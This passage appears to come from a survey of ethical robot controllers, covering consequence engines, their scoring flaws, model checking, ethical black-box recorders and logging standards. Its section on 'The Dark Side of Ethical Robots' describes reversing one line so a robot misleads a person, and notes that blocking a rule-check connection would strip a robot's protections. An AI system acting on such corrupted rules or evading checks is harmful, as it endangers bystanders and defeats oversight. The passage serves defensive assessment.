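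As described earlier, the robot switched only if the best action led the next best by 0.2. Taken literally, this margin would have blocked the rescues, because two interception points well away from the danger both score almost 1 and neither leads by 0.2. An earlier account of the same experiments, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), fits the results better. It measures the margin from the best action to the worst. In the fourth experiment, the worst option was to disobey the order and walk to the dangerous table, which scores −0.67, so interception leads it by 0.92. But this margin doesn't prevent dithering, because two equally good rescues both score far above the worst option and the robot can still alternate between them.

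### Testing whether the person always comes first

The four experiments cover only clear-cut cases, in which the person either reaches the danger or stops well short of it. The formula can give the wrong answer in between:

| Order to go elsewhere? | Rescue | Score | No rescue | Score | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Robot ends 0.5 m from the danger | 0.92 | Person ends at the danger | 0.08 | Rescue |
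| No | Robot ends 0.1 m from the danger | 0.18 | Person ends 0.3 m from it | 0.62 | No rescue |
| Yes | Robot ends 1 m from the danger | 0.25 | Person ends at the danger | 0.08 | Rescue |
| Yes | Robot ends 1 m from the danger | 0.25 | Person ends 0.2 m from it | 0.38 | No rescue |

In all four cases, the rescue would leave the person safe. The robot still breaks the first law in the second case, where it puts its own safety first, and in the fourth, where it puts the order first.

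The mistake comes from comparing two different quantities. The robot scores an action on its own safety and obedience if the action leaves the person safe, but on the person's safety if it leaves them in danger. The second score can be as high as 0.75, while a rescue that means disobeying an order can never score above 0.25, even if the robot is in no danger. Leaving the person between 0.14 m and 0.36 m from the danger therefore scores higher than such a rescue, although the robot's own threshold counts that person as unsafe.

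Adding 2 points to the score of every action that leaves the person safe would correct the mistake, because even the worst of those actions would then outscore the best of the others.

The 2016 version didn't have this problem. It used only the proxy human's score, unless the human was safe and had given no order, in which case it added the robot's score. Every action that kept the human safe therefore scored above 0.75, and every other action scored 0.75 or less. The rule gave no points for obedience. When the human gave an order and wasn't in danger, all the actions scored about the same, so the layer left the ordered destination in place.

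When Vanderelst and Winfield added a second proxy human to this version and made both tables dangerous, the robot unexpectedly went to the slower proxy human, who was further from danger. They thought a reasonable robot would first save whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other. The layer instead added the two proxy humans' safety scores together and chose the single action with the highest total. The robot again saved the slower one when they swapped the speeds, and when they set the speeds equal, small random differences determined which one it saved.

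They had not foreseen this and thought people might consider it unethical. It isn't obviously wrong, because the faster proxy human walked at the robot's speed and may have been hard to catch. But nobody had decided that the robot should save slower people first. The preference came from adding up scores for one action at a time, a method that cannot represent a plan to save one person and then the other.

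### Rules in strict order

Bremner and colleagues replaced the single score with a sequence of comparisons. To choose between two tasks, their robot first compares how far each would leave the person from danger. Only if these are equal does it compare how close each task would bring it to where a person has ordered it to go. If those are equal too, it compares how far each would leave the robot itself from danger. A later comparison can never outweigh an earlier one, so the mistakes in the table above can't occur.

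Two predicted distances are almost never exactly equal, so each rule needs a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold for danger was 1.5 m. If both tasks keep the person further than that from danger, they count as equally good. If only one does, the robot prefers it, and if neither does, the robot prefers the one that keeps the person further from danger.

Bremner and colleagues gave two reasons for changing the method. A single number is quick to compute and easy to tune, but a person reading it afterwards can't easily see why one action beat another. Using a single number also makes formal proof harder (see the next section).

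They repeated the four earlier experiments and reported one representative trial of each, so their results show what the robot can do but not how often it succeeds. With no person in danger and no order, the robot avoided the dangerous object. When ordered to go there, it went. When the proxy human walked towards danger, the robot intercepted it at a point proposed by the planner module. It also intercepted the proxy human when it had been ordered to go to the dangerous object. In that trial, all three interception points were too far from the ordered destination, but the robot checked this only after ruling out the tasks that left the proxy human in danger. After the rescue, it obeyed the order.

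For a fifth experiment, the researchers added two new rules below Asimov's three. If the person is still far from danger, the robot prefers the task that gets it to the meeting point furthest ahead of the person, because the spare time makes up for errors in the predicted walking speeds. If the person is already close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because a Nao may fall over while walking. The researchers also reduced the danger threshold to 1 m. The robot chose a later interception point than before, arrived with time to spare and stood directly in the proxy human's path, whereas in the earlier trials it had arrived from the side.

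These two rules make a rescue more likely to work, but they aren't about ethics in the usual sense. Because they rank below the three laws, they affect the choice only when those laws don't determine it.

A strict order can't weigh a small gain against a large loss. Suppose one task leaves the person 1.40 m from the danger and the robot unharmed, and another leaves the person 1.41 m away and destroys the robot. Both distances are below the 1.5 m threshold, so the robot sacrifices itself for the extra centimetre. If the distances were 1.51 m and 1.52 m, they would count as equal and the robot would stay safe. The robot's ethical choices therefore depend heavily on its thresholds. Bremner and colleagues note that a high threshold for the robot's own safety would make it more inclined to protect itself, and they argue that labelling each threshold at least lets people see its effect.

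### Conflicts between laws and within them

Vanderelst and Winfield chose Asimov's laws because, unlike general theories such as utilitarianism, the laws deal explicitly with robots and people. Critics often object that Asimov wrote them for fiction, and that many of his stories are about the laws going wrong. Vanderelst and Winfield claim no special status for the laws, and Bremner and colleagues say they aren't a viable code for real machines. The same layer could apply any other rule that ranks predicted outcomes.

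Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work on machine ethics in medicine, rejected Asimov's laws because they can conflict. They proposed four duties instead: to respect a patient's autonomy, prevent harm, promote welfare and share resources fairly. When duties conflict, their method changes the order of priority to suit the case. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a robot could resolve conflicts between Asimov's laws in the same way, so they don't consider the four duties a fundamental advance.

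That reply deals with conflicts between laws. It doesn't help when a single law requires two actions that the robot can't both take, as when two people are walking towards danger and it can reach only one. The first law requires the robot to save both, so ranking the laws can't determine which person to save. The robot faced this situation in the third e-puck trial.

Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that anyone can write a complete and consistent set of rules for a complex robot. They suggest a specialised ethics for each kind of machine, because it is easier to define a good driver than a good person. Their example, taken from the Andersons, is a robot that reminds a patient to take medicine. If the patient refuses, the robot keeps reminding them unless the expected benefit of the medicine and the expected harm of missing it are both below a set limit. This is a complete rule for one decision,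 and a health worker can check it.

### What a simulation leaves out

Every robot in these experiments judged actions only by the consequences its simulator could represent. Harm meant being close to a point on the floor. Bremner and colleagues name free will, privacy and dignity as other values that matter for robots in homes and hospitals, but predicted positions don't represent any of these.

The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper considered this objection when Winfield asked whether his robot was ethical at all. She wrote that any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences, even if other things matter too (*How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Robohub, 2015). The robot can therefore take account of one kind of moral consideration, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action overall.

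The main alternatives are harder to build into a robot. A deontological theory judges an action by whether it follows a duty, and often by the intention behind it. Bremner and colleagues point out that this requires attributing states of mind to a machine. Winfield finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with virtue ethics, which judges character.

An engineer can turn some duties into events that the evaluator can detect. For example, "don't enter a bedroom without knocking" becomes a check on whether a simulated path crosses the doorway before a knock. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance and add doors and knocks to the simulator. In the medicine example, too, the estimate of expected harm would come from a health worker or a database, not from a simulation of the patient's body. The robot's main contribution would be to apply that estimate consistently.

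### Stopping people for their own good

A robot that blocks someone's path overrides their decision to go there. In the Nao experiments this looked harmless because the robot assumed that the person didn't know about the danger. That is a sensible default for a hidden hole, but an electrician walking towards an open fuse box probably knows what it is. Telling the robot to get out of the way wouldn't help, because the first law always takes priority over the second and the robot would have to disobey.

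The robot could warn the person first. Vanderelst and Winfield suggest this for a robot that predicts it will hit someone with a door. In the variant described earlier, Winfield's robot gave a warning and stood back after hearing "ok, understood". Standing back respects the choice of an adult who has understood the warning, but it doesn't protect a toddler who has learned the phrase or a patient with dementia who says it out of politeness.

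Designers therefore have to choose which mistake they would rather make. A robot in a factory could reasonably accept an acknowledgement from a trained worker, while one on a dementia ward might need to block the way and call a nurse. The Andersons list respect for autonomy first among their duties, whereas Asimov's laws include it only as obedience. A rule that ranked a person's informed choice above preventing minor harm but below preventing death would need a measure of severity, such as the 0 to 10 scale in the hole example, and a way to judge whether the choice was informed, which none of these robots had.

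### Whose values the robot applies

Someone has to choose the numbers a robot uses to compare outcomes. Winfield and colleagues chose 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If a designer had rated a collision with a frail person at 10, the robot would have let the person walk on rather than collide with them. Vanderelst and Winfield gave an order a weight of 0.75. With a weight of 0.3, their robot would have disobeyed the order to walk into danger.

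Winfield and colleagues concluded that if ethical robots prove practical, roboticists and ethicists will have to design and test them together. Putting the ethical rules in a separate layer makes this easier because an ethicist can study and change them without touching the rest of the controller. Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that different users might prefer different settings. Letting users choose settings gives them more say, but it also makes misuse easier and raises the question of who may adjust a robot that also affects visitors.

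The two-person experiment shows that ethical rules need testing in simulation as well as consultation. An ethicist could have approved the rule "add up the safety of everyone present" without realising that it would send the robot to the slower person. The people who choose the rules need to see what the robot does with them in many simulated situations, including ones that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

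### Should machines make moral decisions at all?

The philosopher James Moor divided machines into four groups. Ethical impact agents include any machine whose use can do good or harm, such as a knife. Implicit ethical agents are designed to avoid harm, like the blunt plastic knives on aircraft or a robot that stops when someone steps in front of it. Explicit ethical agents reason about ethics. Full ethical agents make moral judgements and can justify them, and in Winfield's view the only known ones are adult humans of sound mind. Winfield classes his robot as an explicit ethical agent because it predicts consequences and applies a rule to them. He also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it can't choose to act otherwise or explain its decisions afterwards.

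In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins dispute the case for building machines that reason about morality. They find none of the usual arguments convincing, including that such machines would prevent harm, win public trust, resist immoral use and perhaps reason better than people do. A robot can work where moral questions arise, such as in a hospital, without having to answer them. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safety, which engineers can improve without giving the robot moral reasoning. They place the burden of proof on the builders and argue that commercial development shouldn't go further until the builders meet it.

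Winfield had made the opposite case in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013). Two years earlier he had written that robots cannot be ethical, but his colleague Michael Fisher persuaded him that a minimally ethical robot was possible. He then argued that engineers have a duty to try to build one, because the alternative is to build amoral robots, and that people would probably trust a robot more if it tried to protect them. He recognised that people might think a robot with some moral agency deserved rights, but he expected the benefits to far outweigh that risk. By 2018 he was less confident. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, because people could corrupt the rules. They also insisted that humans are always responsible for a robot's behaviour.

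The dispute is partly about words. The 2014 robot would work just as well if its designers called it a safety device that protects bystanders, and people could approve of it without a theory of moral agency. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's criticism is stronger when a robot has to weigh people's interests against each other or against their own wishes. Deciding which of two people to save, or whether to block an adult who understands the risk, involves more than safety. A manufacturer can avoid delegating some of these decisions by having the robot warn people and call for help, but it can't avoid all of them, because doing nothing while two people walk towards danger is also a policy that somebody chose.

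### Written rules applied by a language model

All the robots described so far needed an engineer to mark each hazard in advance. A household robot would meet far more hazards than anyone could mark, such as a knife near the edge of a table or bleach next to vinegar. Some researchers therefore write the rules in ordinary language and have an AI model trained on text and images apply them to whatever the robot's camera shows.

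Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They call a set of written rules a constitution. To test how well models apply one, they built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of undesirable situations generated from real images and hospital injury reports. The benchmark measures how often a model's judgement of what a robot should do agrees with people's. The researchers also had models write constitutions from these data and amend the rules to make them more nuanced. For instance, a rule against giving people sharp objects needs an exception for passing a knife safely to a cook.

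The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3 per cent agreement with people, higher than with no constitution or with one written by people. The model still disagreed with people on about one question in six. The questions also test only judgement about a described or pictured situation, and a robot needs more than that to act well.

A language model covers a much wider range of situations than Bremner and colleagues' layer, and people who can't program can read and edit its rules. But readable rules don't guarantee predictable decisions. Bremner's robot compares distances in a fixed order, so the same predicted distances always produce the same choice. A language model has to interpret words such as "harm" and "unsafe" each time, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. An engineer can't check every possible input. If two written rules conflict and the constitution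 doesn't rank them, the model also has to decide which matters more.

A written rule also doesn't predict what an action will do. A model may recognise from one image that a person is walking towards an open trapdoor and that the robot ought to help. Choosing how to help still requires predicting whether the robot can get there in time, whether standing in the way will stop the person, and whether a collision would push them in. Rollouts can provide these predictions, so the two methods can be combined, with the robot simulating its candidate actions and the language model checking the predicted outcomes against the written rules. FOREWARN, the policy-steering system described earlier, already works much like this, although it checks outcomes against an instruction rather than a constitution. It takes 3.7 seconds to make a decision, and a pedestrian would cover about 5 m in that time, so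 for now a robot would still need a simpler rule, like the one for the hole, to intervene quickly enough.

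## Checking, recording and protecting the filter's decisions

Experiments can show that a robot follows its ethical rule in the cases tested. Vanderelst and Winfield's Nao robot behaved as intended in all four experiments, even though its formula put obeying an order ahead of a person's safety in some untested cases. To rule out such mistakes, an engineer has to check every case. A computer can do this if the number of cases is finite.

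### Testing every possible run

In model checking, a program tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. If the property fails in any run, the program reports that run as a counterexample.

In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis gives the example of a vehicle with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is one. Its sensors can report four combinations: neither, only an obstacle, only a path, or both. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the vehicle always tries to stop for an obstacle. If the vehicle wrongly gave priority to the path rule, it would fail only when its sensors reported both. A model checker would find this error because it checks every combination, including one that a tester might skip.

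Dennis and her colleagues use a tool built on Java Pathfinder, which runs a Java program and pauses wherever the program could continue in more than one way. The tool follows one branch, then backs up and follows the next, until it has covered them all. The number of branches multiplies with every extra input, so the method suits small decision-making components better than whole robots.

### Two people on a 5 by 5 grid

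Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this method to the consequence engine. They had to rewrite the engine first, because the original was a Python program and their tool needed Java. The new version has two rules. The first simulates every available action and lists what would happen to each person and robot. The second removes all but the best actions for the people, and then all but the best of those for the robot. For each group in turn, it keeps the actions

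{ a : H(a) ≤ H(b) for every other action b },

where H(a) adds up the severity of everything that action a would do to that group. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

The researchers also replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares, because a real floor has infinitely many positions. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two simulated people started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each person had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

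The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because in some runs a person did. The hole lay between them and the robot, which couldn't reach them without falling in first. The researchers therefore proved a weaker property for each person: if the robot has a safe path to that person whenever they are in danger, they never fall in.

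They then exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The first person never fell in, but the second did with a probability of 0.71875. This difference came from the robot's first move, not from anyone's decision that the first person mattered more. The robot always went to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

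These probabilities apply only to the grid. On the grid, the simulated robot always saved at least one person, but the real e-puck did so in about 58 per cent of runs, because it took several seconds to cross a distance the simulated robot covered in one step.

The researchers also tested the engine without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides with something, and the robot collides with something. Each action therefore had 16 possible combinations, and the four together had 16⁴ = 65,536. In all of these cases, the engine selected an action that made the person fall only when the other three did too. This result is more useful than the grid result because it holds wherever the robot is working.

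### Verifying code that also ran a robot

The 2015 proof applied to the rewritten engine, not to the Python program that had driven the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues closed most of that gap by writing their Nao robot's decision module in Python, in a form that another program could automatically translate into a model for the checker.

This form is called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what a program has stored as facts, though they may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Each rule lists steps to carry out when its condition holds. The module in the Nao needed no goals of its own. Its beliefs included "danger is close" and "task 2 is available", and a rule compared the tasks and stored the best one as the current task.

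A model checker can't try every value of a single score like the one the earlier Nao robot used, because there are infinitely many. The comparisons that replaced the score have only a few possible results. For example, task 1 can be better than, worse than or as good as task 2 for the person's safety, whatever the exact distances are.

Even so, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of tasks. A comparison of two tasks has three possible results for the person's danger, three for the robot's orders, three for the robot's own danger, and two each for walking distance and waiting time, which makes 108 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, giving about 1.26 million combinations, and five tasks form ten pairs, giving about 2 × 10²⁰.

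The researchers checked one property for each of Asimov's laws. For the second law, for instance, the robot may reject a task that would leave it closer to where a person ordered it to go only if that task would leave the person in more danger than the chosen one.

| Tasks compared | Assumption | Time per property | States examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43 to 52 seconds | 1,192 |
| 3 | None | Stopped after a week | Not known |
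| 3 | Comparisons are never circular | 64 to 76 hours | 1,708,076 |

Without the assumption in the last row, the checker also tries impossible inputs, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. The robot would then have no best task and would choose none. Distances can't form such a cycle, and Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that their comparisons can't either, provided no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time. They also suggest running a monitor on the robot to detect when an assumption of the proof doesn't hold.

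The robot compared five tasks during its rescues, two from its controller and three from its planner, but the checker never examined a choice among five. Bremner and colleagues consider the check with three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. The checker also examined a translation of the Python code, so a fault in the translator could hide a fault in the robot. They recommend a checker that works directly on Python.

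### What a proof doesn't cover

The proofs show that the robot makes the right choice if its predictions are right. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it acts "for the right reasons". For example, if the simulator predicts that a person will stop 1.6 m from a dangerous object, which is beyond the robot's 1.5 m threshold, the robot carries on with its task. Every property in the proof still holds even if the person keeps walking and gets hurt.

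The Nao robot instead allowed for prediction errors with a safety margin and frequent updates. It counted a person as in danger within 1 m of the object but planned with the 1.5 m threshold, leaving half a metre for error, and it repeated its predictions about once a second. This was ample for a robot walking at 4 cm per second and a proxy human at 2 cm per second, but a pedestrian would cover the half metre in less than 0.4 seconds.

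A proof doesn't show that the values are sensible either. Dennis describes a smart home that wouldn't evacuate people during a fire. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids intending a bad consequence even for a good purpose. Its designers had decided that switching on the lights and making people leave the house were both slightly bad, and an evacuation in the dark needs both. The program could have applied the principle perfectly and still left everyone inside. As well as proving that the program always picks the least bad option, Dennis recommends checking what it does in specific scenarios and whether it meets the safety and legal requirements that take priority.

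Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the 2015 engine also lacks the protection that invariant sets give a safety filter, so a harmless action may leave the engine with only harmful ones at the next decision.

The property can also be wrong. Dennis and colleagues describe their weaker property correctly in words, but the formula in their paper applies only if there is danger and a safe path at every moment of the run. Nobody is in danger at the start, so the formula would be true even of a robot that never moved. In Bremner and colleagues' paper, the formula for the first law swaps the two tasks, so it would forbid the robot from choosing the one that is safer for the person. These are probably printing mistakes, since the descriptions are right, but an assessor needs to check the formulas that the program actually tested.

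### A flight recorder for robots

When a robot causes harm, investigators need to know what it detected, what it predicted and why it chose as it did. Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can find out exactly why a decision was wrong.

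Bremner and colleagues built a recorder into their ethical layer. It kept a timestamped log of the position of everything in the arena, the tasks considered, the predicted result of each, the stored beliefs, the rule applied and the task chosen. They explained the robot's choices directly from these logs. An investigator could use the same data to distinguish between possible causes of an accident. If the person's real path differs from the predicted one, the simulator was wrong. If the prediction was right but the robot chose a worse outcome, the fault is in the rule. If every task in the log was predicted to end badly, the robot had no good option to choose.

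The team built versions of the recorder for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, before it became a draft open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) specifies three types of record. One identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, and another gives the number and dates of the stored records. The third contains data from the robot, such as motor commands, joint positions, sensor readings, camera images, spoken orders and decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

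When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. Flight and car recorders work the same way. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds.

The draft has gaps that matter for a robot with a simulator. Recording decisions is optional, and so is recording the reason for each one. There is no field for rejected actions or predicted outcomes, although a manufacturer can define extra fields. The suggested rate for recording movements and short-range sensor data is once every 2 seconds, but the e-puck's engine produced four sets of scores in that time. Each record has a non-cryptographic checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The checksum would reveal accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could recalculate it.

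### Investigating a staged accident

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested how useful such a recorder is. In February 2024, volunteers acted out an accident in a mock warehouse. One of them, playing a worker called Paul, wore a motorised exoskeleton for lifting boxes. Paul scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Paul then went back to work without a supervisor, and a box fell on him. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and examined the log, which contained 12 readings per second.

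The investigators were highly confident that the second accident happened because the exoskeleton lost power, as the script required, since all the readings had dropped to zero when Paul fell. A manager had blamed Paul's emotional state, and without the log that might have seemed convincing. The investigators recommended a fail-safe to prevent the exoskeleton from locking up under load when the power failed.

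The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he hadn't. But they had little confidence in this conclusion, because a fault that day had prevented the recorder from capturing data from the sensors that detect muscle activity. They recommended an alarm for failures of these sensors. The exoskeleton didn't simulate its actions, so the exercise couldn't test whether investigators can use a log of predictions.

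### Standards up to 2026

The draft standard for the black box is a request for comments and has no legal force. The project's researchers presented it to robotics experts and policymakers at a meeting with a British parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. An engineering standard, IEEE 7001-2021, covers transparency more broadly. It sets measurable levels for five groups of stakeholders, so an assessor can test whether a system reaches them (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023). However, services that audit robots are still scarce, according to *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025).

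Newer rules on logging cover AI systems in general. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (reproduced by Better Regulation) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Two standards are meant to support this requirement, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as different users or surroundings. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished.

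*Embodied AI* (2025) proposes that standards require robots to have a black box that keeps the sensor data and, if possible, the reasoning from the minutes before an accident. It warns that the recorder also gives intruders another way to steal private data. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a certified record for groups of AI agents as a successor to the ethical black box. The record is designed to support investigations that look for lessons without assigning blame, and to estimate for courts and insurers how much each party contributed to the harm.

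### One changed line

A recorder helps after an accident, and a proof applies to the code that was checked, but someone could still change the rule later. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield tested how large a change would make a helpful robot harmful.

The experiment was based on the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a Nao robot acting as a proxy human chose one by walking to it. Only one button was correct. A second Nao knew which one, but the proxy human didn't. The second Nao had five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button.

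About once a second, it used the proxy human's direction of movement to work out which button the proxy human was heading for. It then predicted where both robots would end up after each of the five actions, assuming that the proxy human would follow its pointing. It scored each robot's predicted distance from the wrong button with the formula used for distance from danger in the earlier Nao experiments. A higher score meant a better outcome for that robot.

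The final line of the evaluation combined the proxy human's score q_h and the robot's own score q_r into a value for the action, and the researchers changed only this line:

| Version | Value of an action | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Pointed to the correct button if the proxy human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | q_r | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the proxy human did |
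| Aggressive | −q_h | Pointed to the wrong button if the proxy human was heading for the correct one |

The aggressive version gained nothing from making the proxy human lose. When the proxy human was already heading for the wrong button, the robot did not intervene.

This result follows from the design, because a robot needs the same knowledge to harm someone as to help them. It has to know what is good for them and predict how its actions will affect them. The simulator only produces predictions, and the evaluation rule determines what the robot uses them for. Here a minus sign in the rule was enough to reverse that use, so keeping the rule separate from the simulator helps attackers as well as ethicists.

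The researchers had full access to the code, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could gain access to it. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield describes three ways an ethical robot could become harmful. A dishonest manufacturer could build in the harmful behaviour. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield considers hacking the most serious risk, because a hacker could change the rules, perhaps in a whole fleet of driverless cars at once.

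Fixed settings would guard against the second of these. Winfield suggests guarding against hackers by encrypting the rules or making the robot check them with a secure server, but he doubts that either would stop a determined attacker willing to steal the keys. If the check fails, the robot described in the paper shuts down. The one in the Robohub article continues without its ethical rules, so an attacker could remove the protection just by blocking the connection.

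Leaving out explicit ethical rules doesn't remove the danger that someone will turn a robot into a weapon, as long as the robot still has a simulator and a score. The corridor robot had only a safety rule, which subtracted a large penalty whenever another robot came too close. If someone changed that minus to a plus, the robot would seek out close encounters. Winfield argues that explicit ethical rules make a robot especially vulnerable because they concentrate its behaviour in a few lines, and that a robot without them would be far harder to turn into a weapon. His argument underestimates the risk from other robots that predict people's movements.

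Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers can't prevent such misuse by themselves, and call for regulation backed by law. Technical checks can support such a law. For example, a regulator could require manufacturers to repeat the formal proof after every change to the rule, which would catch a reversed comparison. This works only if somebody also confirms that the robots in use are running the version that passed.

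### A checklist for an assessor

1. Model error: compare predicted and actual paths recorded where the robot will work, with separate results for each kind of hazard. The safety margin should be larger than the error at the last moment when the robot can still avoid harm.

2. Loop rate: measure the time from a change in the surroundings to the robot's response, which can be almost two full cycles. Work out how far the robot and the fastest person nearby could move towards each other in that time, and compare this with the safety distance. Then interrupt the simulator and see whether the robot stops, carries on unprotected or falls back on a simpler reflex.

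3. No safe action: create a situation in which every candidate action fails. The robot should have a backup that it has already tested. If the backup is to stop, test it with people walking towards the robot and with the robot carrying something that could spill.

4. Other agents: find out what the simulator assumes people will do, and test the robot with people who break the assumption by turning suddenly, refusing to make way or blocking it on purpose. Include a meeting between two identical robots, and a case in which two people need help at once.

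5. Logs: choose a past decision at random and ask the manufacturer to reconstruct it from the log alone, including the rejected actions and their predicted outcomes. Check how soon new data replace the old, whether an alarm sounds when a sensor stops recording, and who can read or alter the records.

6. Changes to the rule: get a list of everyone who can edit the rule, its thresholds or its weights, including through remote updates. Confirm that the installed version is the one that passed the tests and proofs, and find out what the robot does when it can't confirm this itself.
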